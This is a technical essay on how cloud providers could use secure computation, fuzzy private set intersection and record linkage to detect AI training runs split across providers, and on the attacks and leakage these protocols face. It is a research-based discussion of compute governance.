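A similarity threshold of 0.75 would fail to link Example AI's records under different names, and would wrongly link Example AI to another company. Removing legal forms such as "Ltd" before comparing names fixes the missed match but not the false one, because "Example AI" and "Sample AI" still score 0.80.

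### Recovering names from the encodings

The secret key protects the names from a dictionary attack by the operator. But a Bloom filter has to preserve the resemblance between names, which an attacker can exploit. For example, a common letter pair sets the same bits in the filters of many names.

*Cryptanalysis of Basic Bloom Filters Used for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2014) describes an attack on encoded surnames that needs only a public list of the most common surnames. The attacker works out which letter pairs could be in each filter and assembles names from them. One suggested defense was to put several fields, such as name and birthplace, into a single filter. Kroll and Steinmetzer broke this version too in *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014). Their program detected the bit patterns of individual letter pairs, used an optimization algorithm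 to match patterns to pairs, and compared the result with lists of frequent values.

A later attack, described by Vidanage, Christen and colleagues in *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, uses the similarities between encoded records instead of their individual bits. The attacker links similar encoded records into a network, builds a second network from a list of known names, and looks for records that occupy the same position in both. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) plays down the danger from such attacks because the attacker needs a list of names very similar to the encoded one. That objection is reasonable for hospital patients but weak for large cloud customers, most of whose names an attacker could compile from public sources.

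Researchers have tried to harden the encodings in several ways:

- Salting mixes a stable detail, such as the customer's country, into each letter pair before hashing, so that the same pair sets different bits for different groups. The German Research Foundation (DFG), in *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, reported that salting significantly lowers the success rate of attacks. But if two providers record different countries for a customer, they will probably miss the match.
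- Folding cuts the filter in half and combines the halves bit by bit.
- Bit flipping changes some bits at random, to provide differential privacy. Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026) put their verdict in the subtitle of their paper on the method: "Protecting the bits but not the people".
- Diffusion makes every published bit depend on several bits of the original filter.

Diffusion seemed the strongest of these until *Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) re-identified up to 91.6 percent of the records in a diffusion-based encoding. The paper counted all the standard encodings as already vulnerable and described this one as the only secure scheme left before the attack. It also proposed a replacement, SAUL, which other researchers have had little time to attack.

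*Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025) reports that most applications nevertheless use encodings of this general type because they are fast and link records about as accurately as plain text does. Secure computation offers provable privacy but requires much more computation. Hospitals with millions of patients may have little choice but to use encodings, whereas compute providers have customer lists short enough for secure computation.

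### Fuzzy private set intersection

Fuzzy PSI finds entries that lie within an agreed distance of each other and reveals nothing about the rest. The comparison is cryptographically protected, so nobody receives encodings to study.

The system closest to what compute providers would need comes from humanitarian aid. Rausch and colleagues built xDup to find people registered with more than one aid organization, where reliable ID numbers are often unavailable. It splits seven fields, including the person's name, date of birth and parents' names, into letter pairs. It then applies 511 hash functions, each of which reduces the whole set of pairs to one bit. Similar records get the same bit from most of these functions, while unrelated records get the same bit from only about half. xDup flags two records as a possible match if at most 132 of their 511 bits differ.

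The parties use oblivious transfer to count the bits that differ between their records. In oblivious transfer, one side obtains one of several values without revealing which one it chose. For example, the American provider's record might be 101 and the French provider's 111, with both calculating modulo 4.

1. For each bit, the French provider draws a random number, here 2, 3 and 1. It offers the number itself in case the American bit is the same as its own, and the number plus one in case it differs.
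2. The American provider obtains the value for each of its bits. It gets 2, then 3 + 1 = 4, which leaves 0, and then 1.
3. The American provider's values add up to 3. The French provider's random numbers add up to 6, which leaves 2. The difference, 3 − 2 = 1, is the number of differing bits, but neither provider knows both sums.
4. The French provider prepares the answer, "match" or "no match", for every sum the American provider might have. The American provider obtains the answer for its own sum and nothing else.

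xDup does this for every pair of records, so the cost grows with the product of the list lengths. For two lists of 4,096 records, it took 267 seconds over a fast connection and 462 seconds over a slower one, and the parties exchanged 10.1 gigabytes. At the same rate, two lists of 5,000 would take about seven minutes on the fast connection and 15 gigabytes. The best exact protocol handles lists 16 times as long as those in the test in 0.02 seconds. Still, two providers could easily run a fuzzy match every night.

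In tests against a database of 131,072 records, xDup missed 0.57 percent of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098 percent of the people who had none. These results may not carry over to companies, because Rausch and colleagues used American voter records with artificial errors, and company names have fewer distinguishing features. On names alone, "Example AI Ltd" and "Sample AI Ltd" would differ in about 64 of the 511 bits on average, well within the limit. A version for companies would need its own threshold and probably other fields.

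A less resource-intensive method reduces each record to 100 fingerprints, chosen so that similar records probably share at least one, and runs ordinary PSI on the fingerprints. Rausch and colleagues also tested this method and found only 86.5 percent of duplicates when they held the false-positive rate to about the same level.

Much faster protocols exist for entries that are points in space, each described by a short row of numbers. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that matched two lists of 4,096 points in 1.3 to 3.7 seconds, depending on the settings. Two earlier protocols took from 43 seconds to more than eight minutes on the same machine. The new protocol first gives nearby points a common code, then compares only points with the same code.

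This shortcut requires the points on each list to lie far enough apart, and customer lists may well not meet that condition, because companies in the same group often have nearly identical names. Names are also hard to express in so few numbers. Rausch and colleagues expected to need more than 50 for each record, while Yang, Hao and colleagues tested up to 16. Yang, Hao and colleagues' protocol protects only against semi-honest parties, and they did not know how to protect against malicious ones without losing much of the speed.

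*Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds up to 43.7 times those of earlier protocols. It also reports that one of those protocols, published in 2025, leaks information about a party's entries because it reuses a random mask. The paper describes fuzzy PSI as being in a "comparatively early research phase", which is a good reason to give researchers time to find flaws in a new protocol before using it on customer lists.

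Banks could use a method designed for names. *Privacy-preserving Fuzzy Name Matching for Sharing Financial Intelligence* (Kasyap, Atmaca and colleagues, 2024) describes one that compares short numerical signatures of names under homomorphic encryption. Searching for 1,000 names among 10,000 took about 100 seconds. At that rate, matching two lists of 5,000 would take roughly four minutes, so the main difficulty for lists of this size is accuracy.

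### Twenty-five million pairs

If two providers each list 5,000 customers, there are 25 million pairs to compare. A comparison that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million would produce 25 false matches. If the providers share ten customers and the comparison finds them all, 25 of the 35 matches are wrong. Ten providers with lists of the same size form 45 pairs of lists, which would give 1,125 false matches at the same error rate.

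Comparing a second field can reduce this number sharply if unrelated customers rarely have the same value in it. The table uses an assumed chance of 1 in 5 that two unrelated customers have the same country of incorporation, and 1 in 1,000 that they have the same recorded owner.

| Rule for a match | Unrelated pairs that pass | False matches, two providers | False matches, ten providers |
|---|---|---|---|
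| Similar name | 1 in 1 million | 25 | 1,125 |
| Similar name and same country | 1 in 5 million | 5 | 225 |
| Similar name and same owner | 1 in 1 billion | 0.025 | about 1 |

EpiLink, an older matching algorithm that Rausch and colleagues used for comparison, weights fields by the same logic. If f is the chance that unrelated records agree on a field and e the chance that matching records disagree on it, agreement on that field multiplies the odds of a true match by (1 − e)/f. In their test data, this factor was 1.7 for gender and about 20,000 for a first name.

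The table multiplies the chances as if the fields were independent. Companies with similar names are more likely to have the same country or owner, so the improvement would be smaller than the table shows. A strict rule also misses true matches. If one provider has no owner on file for a tenth of the shared customers, requiring the same owner misses all of them.

Payment details are even more distinctive. Two unrelated customers almost never use the same bank account, so exact PSI on account numbers would find some shared customers without comparing names. But a large company has many accounts, and if it is hiding a divided run, it can pay each provider from a different account.

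Matching on extra fields puts more sensitive data at risk, because a company's name is usually public but its owners' birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers are not. Fuzzy PSI hides these fields during the match. If the providers instead send Bloom filters to an operator, an attacker who breaks the encoding may learn about people as well as companies. Providers would also have to collect and standardize the details, which creates more files that someone could steal.

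Leaving the fields out also reduces privacy, because somebody has to check the matches. In the process that xDup supports, a committee compares the full records of every suspected duplicate, so Rausch and colleagues treated a low false-positive rate as a privacy requirement. If cloud providers checked matches this way, matching on names alone would expose the records of 25 unrelated pairs of customers, while matching on the owner as well would usually expose none. Reviewers could also see the details in stages and stop as soon as they can rule out a match.

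### Shared identifiers, subsidiaries and resellers

A shared identifier would make most of these methods unnecessary. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity worldwide. If both providers have verified a customer's LEI, they hold the same code however they spell the name, and can use the fast exact protocols again. Rausch and colleagues noted that simpler solutions are possible where unique identifiers exist, and Verslype and colleagues built LetheLink around a common identifier because approximate matching takes significantly more computation. Many companies have no LEI, so governments would have to require one for renting large amounts of computing power. Even then, LEIs would not reveal common ownership, because every subsidiary has its own code.

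To find subsidiaries of the same group, each provider would also have to enter the codes of its customers' parent companies, and all the providers would have to trace ownership equally far. Suppose a Dutch holding company owns one subsidiary, a holding company in Dubai owns another, and the same parent owns both holding companies. Providers that record only the direct owner will find no match. Many ownership chains end with people, who generally have no LEI, so the providers would have to match names and birth dates and would face the spelling problem again.

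Ownership can also link customers whose training runs are unrelated. An individual who holds 25 percent of each of two rival developers counts as a beneficial owner of both under the US Treasury definition, even if neither developer is involved in the other's training runs. Adding owners to the match would find more divided runs, but also more groups of customers that somebody has to examine and dismiss.

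Resellers cause both false matches and missed matches. If two unrelated developers use the same reseller, one to buy from the American provider and the other to buy from the French one, the reseller is on both lists and is counted as a shared customer. A developer who buys from each provider through a different reseller is missed, since the lists contain two different names. Better matching software cannot correct either error, because the providers' records don't include the end customer. Resellers would have to take part in the match or pass their customers' details to the provider.

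## Can secure computation link parts of one training run held by different providers?

Even if a match shows the three providers that one company rents from all of them, the company's jobs may be unrelated. It may be training a model on the American cluster, answering its users' questions on the French one and simulating proteins on the one in Singapore. To find a divided run, somebody has to decide which jobs belong together, add up their operations and compare the total with the threshold.

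*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, repeats an earlier judgment that linking parts of a training run split across providers is "challenging" unless the providers share information. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) worked out what the providers would have to share and how to use it.

### Which jobs to add up

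Their method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs.
- These companies can record how many operations a job uses, how fast it runs and how much data it moves, without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They check who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body, perhaps under customer identifiers instead of legal names.
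- Developers want a new model within about 18 months. If avoiding detection stretches a run to three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the method a success, because the leading models will have moved on by then.

The first step is to classify each job by three measurements: total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three or if the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and a job below all three is cleared. If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job, because many small jobs may add up to a large one. They argue that disguising a job does not help the customer much, because fake activity can only add to the three measurements and the real training still needs its operations,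 speed and bandwidth.

The second step takes all of one customer's possible training jobs and goes through every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last.

1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, since each may have continued from the partly trained model that the previous one produced.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
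3. It adds the two groups together.

If any of these totals reaches the legal threshold, or if the total divided by the time exceeds the speed threshold, the customer is referred to the inspectors.

Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold in rule 2 by multiplying the size of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) by the number of updates in training, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 2 terabytes. Over 200,000 updates, ordinary training would move about 400,000 terabytes between two sites, well above the lowered threshold.

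Each of the three jobs in the running example uses 4 × 10^25 operations, so each is at least potentially training. If they ran one after another, rule 1 adds them up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the company is caught. If they ran at the same time, rule 2 gives the same total only if the providers saw enough data pass between the sites.

The speed test would catch the company sooner, but it would also flag many other customers. Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold low enough that nobody who stays below it can train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,700 H100 chips at 40 percent of peak speed. The company rents 13,000 from each provider. Read literally, the rules send it to the inspectors on any single provider's evidence, along with every other customer that keeps 2,700 chips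 busy, even if that customer only runs a finished model. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training. But thousands of customers may now rent on that scale for other purposes, so the method would have to rely mostly on the test of total operations to decide which customers to flag.

Seferis and Fist support their argument with algorithms and scenarios, but they did not test the method on real cloud data. They noted that the public datasets of cloud jobs are unrepresentative of frontier training. The method's second step starts from a customer's identity, so it misses a run split between shell companies unless the providers have traced those companies to one owner.

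The fourth assumption is politically the hardest. Replacing names with identifiers would not hide much from a central body that receives the date and size of every large job, because only a handful of companies run the largest ones. Secure multiparty computation could add up the job sizes without anyone receiving these reports.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Suppose the company's jobs are slightly smaller than before: 4 × 10^25 operations at the American provider, 3.5 × 10^25 at the French one and 3 × 10^25 at the Singaporean one. In units of 10^24, these are 40, 35 and 30, and the threshold is 100. The providers calculate modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits of any sum.

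Each provider splits its figure into three shares. It draws two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other providers.

| | American provider holds | French provider holds | Singaporean provider holds | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 40 | 512 | 731 | 797 | 40 |
| Shares of 35 | 120 | 455 | 460 | 35 |
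| Shares of 30 | 905 | 88 | 37 | 30 |
| Column total | 537 | 274 | 294 | 105 |

The French provider learns nothing from the 731 it receives from the American one, because every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely. Even if the French and Singaporean providers pool their shares, 731 and 797, the missing share could be any number, so the American figure could be too.

Each provider then adds up its own column. If they published the three totals, everyone could work out the sum, 105. To reveal less, they instead enter the totals into a second secure computation, which compares the sum with 100 and outputs only "above".

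Computers compare numbers by adding and multiplying bits. The providers can add their shares of the bits without communicating. To multiply the American provider's secret bit by the French provider's, they can use oblivious transfer, in which one side obtains one of two values without revealing which.

1. The American provider draws a random bit, say 1. It offers this bit in case the French bit is 0, and the random bit plus its own secret bit in case the French bit is 1. Modulo 2, the second offer is 1 + 1 = 0.
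2. The French provider's bit is 1, so it obtains the 0.
3. The American provider now holds 1 and the French provider holds 0. These are shares of the product, since 1 + 0 = 1 × 1, and neither provider can tell what the product is.

Comparing numbers of this size takes dozens of such multiplications, or a few hundred thousand for a list of 5,000 customers. Current methods produce millions of oblivious transfers per second. Distance causes more delay than computation, because a message takes roughly 0.2 seconds to travel from Paris to Singapore and back, and a comparison may need 10 or 20 exchanges. The providers can compare all the customers' totals in the same exchanges, so they would still have the answer within seconds.

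The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. If it were 1,000, a total of 1,040 would come out as 40 and look harmless. Real systems therefore often use a modulus as large as 2^64.

As described, the protocol protects only against semi-honest parties. A malicious provider could add 50 to its column total and cause a false alarm, or subtract 50 and hide its customer. Stronger protocols attach a secret checksum to every share, which exposes such changes. Li and colleagues distinguish two further guarantees. Fairness means that a cheater gets the result only if the honest participants do. Guaranteed output means that nobody can prevent the result by quitting, which matters here because a provider might prefer no result to one that would lose it a large customer. When the result depends on all three shares, any one provider can stop the computation. Shamir's secret sharing could let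 any two of the three finish it, but any two could then combine their shares and read the third one's figures.

Organizations have added up secret-shared figures on a large scale. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes a system that the nonprofit ISRG built in 2020 with Apple, Google and others to measure how well phone warnings about Covid exposure worked. It uses Prio, a method that Boneh and Corrigan-Gibbs invented in 2017. Each phone splits its data between servers, which add up the shares they receive. The servers can also check that a phone's figure is in the permitted range without seeing the figure. A similar check would stop a provider from entering a number outside the permitted range, but not a false number within it.

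### Combining the sum with the match

The table of shares depends on the providers knowing which of their figures belong to the same company. They could find out with ordinary PSI, but then they would learn the names of all their shared customers, including those far below the threshold.

PSI with sums avoids this. *On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, explains how Google used it to measure advertising. Google knows who saw an advertisement, a shop knows who bought something and how much they spent, and the two want to know the total spent by people on both lists. For cloud customers, the American provider would enter a list of names, and the French provider would enter names and the number of operations each customer bought.

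1. The providers scramble both lists twice, as in the Diffie–Hellman protocol, and the French provider returns the American names in random order. It attaches an encrypted number of operations to each of its own names.
2. The American provider finds the matches, uses homomorphic encryption to add up their encrypted numbers, and returns the encrypted sum.
3. The French provider decrypts the sum.

Both providers learn how many customers they share, and the French provider learns how many operations those customers bought from it. Neither learns who the shared customers are. To get the total at both providers, they have to run the protocol again with the roles reversed.

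On a typical day, each pair of companies in Google's system ran the protocol about 1,000 times, with around 100,000 entries on each list. In tests on lists of that size, one run took 74 seconds and cost 0.084 cents, while a version with newer, lattice-based encryption took 47 seconds and cost 0.075 cents. At the slower rate, matching two lists of 5,000 cloud customers would take about four seconds. Ion and colleagues kept the old Diffie–Hellman method because network traffic cost them more than computing and this method needs little of it, and because people in several businesses had to understand and audit the protocol. They accepted only semi-honest security.

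Others have applied the method to government records. Athur Raghuvir, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol*, built a trial system that two US states could use to count the voters on both their rolls and total the money spent on those voters. An earlier program, Crosscheck, had put nearly 100 million voter records into one poorly protected database, and its inaccurate matches led counties to delete eligible voters. Kulshrestha and Mayer (2022), in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, extended PSI with sums to more than two parties so that US intelligence agencies and communications companies could estimate how often the agencies incidentally collect Americans' communications.

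A total for all shared customers is not enough to find a divided run. If the providers share ten customers who together bought 110 units, one may have bought 101 and the others 1 each, or all ten may have bought 11. Athur Raghuvir and colleagues also added up the squares of the figures, which helps a little. The squares add up to 10,210 in the first case and 1,210 in the second. Governments could tell that one customer dominates the total, but not which one or whether anyone exceeds the threshold.

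Circuit PSI can answer that question. It keeps the matches hidden and passes them directly to a further computation.

1. The providers sort their customers into small bins by a hash of the name, so that a shared customer lands in the same bin on both sides. They fill empty places with dummies.
2. Inside the secure computation, they compare the names in each bin. The result is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and it stays split into shares.
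3. They multiply the French figure by this result and add it to the American figure. A shared customer with 40 and 65 units gets 40 + 1 × 65 = 105. If the names differ, the American customer keeps its own 40, since 40 + 0 × 65 = 40.
4. They compare each total with 100 and release only the customers above it.

Ion and colleagues found that the general methods that could do this cost about 20 times as much as Google's protocol. At that ratio, matching two lists of 100,000 entries would cost about 1.7 cents. Even if protection against malicious parties multiplied the cost several times, a daily match between two providers would still be cheap.

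With ten providers, a design with two operators might be simpler. Each provider replaces its customers' names with codes, using a key split among several governments. It splits each figure into two shares and sends one to each operator, labeled with the customer's code. Each operator adds up its shares for each code. Together, the operators use secure computation to check the combined totals against the threshold, and release only the codes whose totals exceed it. The operators would see how many providers serve the customer behind each code, and they could read the figures if they colluded. Li and colleagues propose a similar design for banks, in which several agencies hold the encrypted values and decrypt only the few that look suspicious.

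Any of these designs can handle dates simply. The second step of Seferis and Fist's method checks every possible group of a customer's jobs, and 20 jobs form more than a million groups. Each provider could instead start by entering one figure per customer, the total operations over the past 18 months. Operation counts are never negative, so if the combined total is below the threshold, no group of jobs within that period exceeds it. If the total is above the threshold, the customer may have a divided run or several unrelated jobs, and details of the jobs are necessary only in that case.

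### Evidence other than the customer's identity

Those details would also be the only lead if the company had ordered each job through a different shell company. According to Seferis and Fist, who rely on *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers already collect much of this information, but not some of the most useful parts.

| Evidence | What providers already record | What they might have to start recording |
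|---|---|---|
| Timing | Start and length of each job | Activity within the job, which only some providers log |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips and machines | Nothing |
| Traffic | Volume of data entering and leaving a cluster | Which job at which other provider received the data |
| The model | Nothing, for the sake of the customer's privacy | A fingerprint of the model at the start and end of each job |

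Timing rules out few candidates. Two unrelated three-month jobs that start on random dates in the same year have about a 44 percent chance of overlapping. Among 5,000 such jobs, about 5.5 million of the 12.5 million possible pairs would overlap. Jobs that run one after another are no easier to pick out, because many jobs end and others begin on any given day.

Hardware is also weak evidence, because the parts of one run need not use the same chips. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train one model on chips from both companies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google researchers mixed two types of the company's own chips in one run and got the same quality as when every group of chips waited for the slowest. A difference in chips therefore does not rule out a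 link between workloads at two providers, and a match is little evidence of one if the chip is popular.

Traffic is better evidence, because a divided run has to combine its parts. The second rule depends on how much data two particular jobs exchanged, so both providers would need to record where the data went as well as how much left each cluster. They could then compare their records inside the secure computation, which would show only whether the two jobs exchanged more than the limit.

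A fingerprint of the model would be the best evidence for linking jobs that run one after another. If the French job starts with the model that the American job ended with, the two fingerprints are identical and exact PSI finds the match in seconds. A match would nearly prove that the jobs are linked, but the lack of one would be little evidence that they aren't. Providers do not look at customers' models, so the chips would have to produce and sign the fingerprints. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building such functions into chips and servers would take two to four years.

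### Training with little communication between sites

In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates after every step, so developers want them close together. Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange updates. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100, and compressing the updates cuts it further.

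Seferis and Fist knew of these methods but thought their rules would still work. The experiments they cited used four servers to train models of at most a billion parameters and reduced communication 500-fold. They argued that at frontier scale even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be large and would come in regular bursts that providers could recognize. They thought the rules would fail only if the parts of a run could train almost independently.

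Much larger runs have followed. The table shows some of the largest that used ordinary internet connections. I estimated the computation each run used with the usual rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
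| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its run as the largest of this kind. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94 percent of the time. The finished model scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the conventional way on almost twice as many tokens. Another run, Pluralis-8B, used mostly consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines joined and left over 40 days, and that the run was 63 percent as efficient as one on H100 chips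 in a single place.

All these runs are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Covenant-72B used about 0.5% of that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet runs at the time were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. Internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

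That forecast is less reassuring about divided runs than it seems. Epoch AI expected the volunteers' networks to run short of chips, and judged that internet bandwidth would probably not prevent much larger runs. A company that rents 13,000 chips from each of three clouds already has the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community training over the internet from training by large companies across several of their own data centers. Training across company data centers is the better comparison, and its losses look small. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of its speed in one data center. Douillard and colleagues divided training among eight groups of chips and matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.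 Their method also sends a small piece of the model at every step, so the traffic no longer comes in the bursts that Seferis and Fist hoped to recognize.

Traffic therefore becomes weaker evidence. Two jobs may belong to the same run even if little traffic passes between them, and heavy traffic does not show that anyone is hiding a run, because training across sites may become routine. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single run spread over a dozen sites, because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Providers could lower the limit in the second rule, but they would then link more unrelated jobs, since many customers copy large files between clouds.

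The first rule and the simple total for each customer do not depend on traffic. Low-communication training mainly makes it harder to link jobs whose customers appear to be unrelated, so ownership records become more important. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It cites Mueller, who argues that controlling AI computing would require total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection is stronger against attempts to watch every computer than against a match among ten large clouds.

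### Is the total still worth computing?

A threshold on operations makes sense only if operations are a reasonable guide to what a model can do. They are a very good guide as long as developers keep the model's design, data and training method the same. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin, a project that develops language models in public, can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent.

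Marin's next recipe, however, was 6.7 times as efficient in theory and 3.6 times as fast in practice on the team's chips. If the theoretical gain held at larger scale, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.5 × 10^25. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training becomes about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. They recommend revising the thresholds regularly.

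Developers also devote more computing to the stages after initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from those that score well. Writing the answers is inference, which needs far less communication between chips than ordinary training does. Epoch AI reports that in the INTELLECT-2 run, the machines that wrote answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. A count of computing that excludes inference would miss most of such a run, but including inference would also pick up companies that merely have many users. Some of the risk may depend on how people use a finished model, and *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys ways to govern AI at that stage.

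The total is still worth computing as a first filter. It identifies customers with enough computing power to train a very capable model, and nobody can yet train a frontier model without a lot of computing power. But exceeding the threshold doesn't mean a customer has trained anything remarkable, and a customer just below it may have better training methods.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would change the threshold value in the secure computation from 100 to 10, which would require no extra computation. However, inspectors would examine many more ordinary customers, and governments would have to agree on the new threshold. If governments ran the comparison at both thresholds, they would learn roughly how much each customer bought.

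## How much do the answers themselves give away?

Output leakage is whatever someone can infer from a protocol's results, even when the protocol itself is secure. The comparison at two thresholds is a mild case. A provider that chooses its list to spy on a competitor can learn much more.

### Learning names from a count

Suppose the American and French providers use a protocol that reveals only how many customers they share. If the American provider enters only one name, the answer is 1 if the French provider serves that company and 0 if not.

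Most protocols show each side how long the other's list is, so the French provider could refuse lists of fewer than 1,000 names. The American provider could still enter its target with 999 other companies and get, say, 37 matches. If it then replaced the target with an invented name, ran the protocol again and got 36, it would know that the target is a customer of the French provider. Both lists would meet the minimum length, and the French provider could not see what changed because the lists are encrypted.

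This can also happen without bad intent. If the providers match their lists every day and the American one gains a single customer on Tuesday, a rise of one in Wednesday's match count suggests that the French provider serves the new customer too.

Testing one name at a time is slow. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study how much faster an attacker could go. Its basic attack is a kind of binary search. Suppose the American provider wants to know which of six companies the French provider serves, and the answer is companies 1 and 2.

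1. It enters all six companies and gets 2.
2. It enters companies 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2 again. Companies 4, 5 and 6 are therefore not French customers, and it needs no run to check them.
3. It enters companies 1 and 2 and gets 2. Both are French customers, and company 3 is not.

After three runs, the attacker has learned whether each of the six names is on the other side's list. This works only if the attacker can choose a new list after each answer and the other side's list stays the same.

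Guo and colleagues' second attack starts with the entries most likely to be on the other list. In a Covid-19 contact-tracing scenario, it found the tokens (random codes used in place of names) of 25.9 infected patients on average in 135 runs, 1.5 times as many as the basic attack. Across three scenarios, the two attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other list on average. A cloud provider could easily guess which entries are likely to be on a competitor's list, for example by starting with AI developers based in the competitor's home country.

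In *AnonPSI*, Jiang, Du and Yan (2024) looked for the best attack when the number of runs is limited, and found that splitting a list in half is often inefficient. Suppose an attacker knows that three of eight people are on the other list and has one run left. If it enters four of the eight, it learns the status of 0.57 people on average. If it enters only two, it learns the status of 0.93, because two people are more likely than four to all have the same status.

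### Learning names from a total

Jiang and colleagues at TikTok tested their attacks on advertising records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. One brand had 22,615 buyers, of whom 4,762 had clicked on its advertisements. In fewer than 20 runs, their best attack revealed whether each of roughly a tenth of the buyers had clicked. It used both the number of buyers who appeared in both datasets and the total they had spent.

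The same method would work against Google's protocol for adding up the purchases of shared customers. Suppose the French provider enters its true list of five customers, who bought 40, 29, 17, 6 and 3 units of computing, and runs the protocol once. It learns that it shares two of them with the American provider and that these two bought 43 units in total. Only 40 and 3 add up to 43, so it knows which two they are.

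Longer lists offer some protection because more combinations of customers fit the total, but precise figures can remove that protection. A list of 5,000 customers contains about 21 billion possible groups of three. If providers record operations to 12 digits, probably only one of these groups has the right total. A computer could find it, given some time, without any further runs. Rounding every figure to the nearest 10^24 operations would leave many groups with the same total and would hardly affect a comparison with 10^26.

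In *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, Falzon and Tang (2025) attacked a more general protocol, Private Join and Compute. Each side attaches a number to each of its entries, and the protocol multiplies the two numbers for every shared entry and outputs the sum. Cloud providers could use it to weight some jobs more than others.

Suppose the French provider's figures are all below 1,000 units. The American provider enters three companies with the weights 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and gets the result 35,000,012. The first company therefore bought 12 units from the French provider (the last three digits), the second bought none (the middle three), and the third bought 35 (the remaining digits). A single run has revealed which companies are customers and how much they bought. For longer lists the weights would become too large for the software, so the American provider gives whole groups of names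 the same weight and discards every group that contributes zero.

A rule against very large weights would stop this attack but not another by Falzon and Tang, which uses random inputs that the attacker can fix in advance. Each result gives the attacker one equation. Finding 1,000 unknown figures normally takes 1,000 equations, but far fewer will do if nearly all the figures are zero. In the tests, 133 runs were enough to find ten shared entries among 1,000 candidates, along with their exact figures. A variant still recovered everything exactly when each result contained random noise with a standard deviation of 5, on figures between −1,000 and 1,000. The attack also works on a plain count if the attacker enters a different random selection of names each time.

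Falzon and Tang assumed that the other side's list does not change between runs and that the attacker knows the range of possible figures. After they reported their findings, the maintainers of Google's software added a warning about repeated runs on the same or similar lists.

### One or two runs can be enough

Private set union reveals every entry that is on either list but hides which entries are on both. Governments could use it to compile one list of all large cloud customers. A provider that saw the result could remove its own customers and learn which other companies its competitor serves, so only the identity of their shared customers would stay hidden.

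*Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) showed that two runs reveal this as well. Suppose the French provider serves companies 3 and 5. The American provider first enters companies 1 and 2, and the union is 1, 2, 3 and 5. It then enters companies 3 and 4, and the union is 3, 4 and 5. Its two lists have no name in common, so the companies in both unions, 3 and 5, must come from the French list. The attacker needs only two non-overlapping lists, which can be as long as the rules require. With a million entries on the other side, the calculation took seconds at most.

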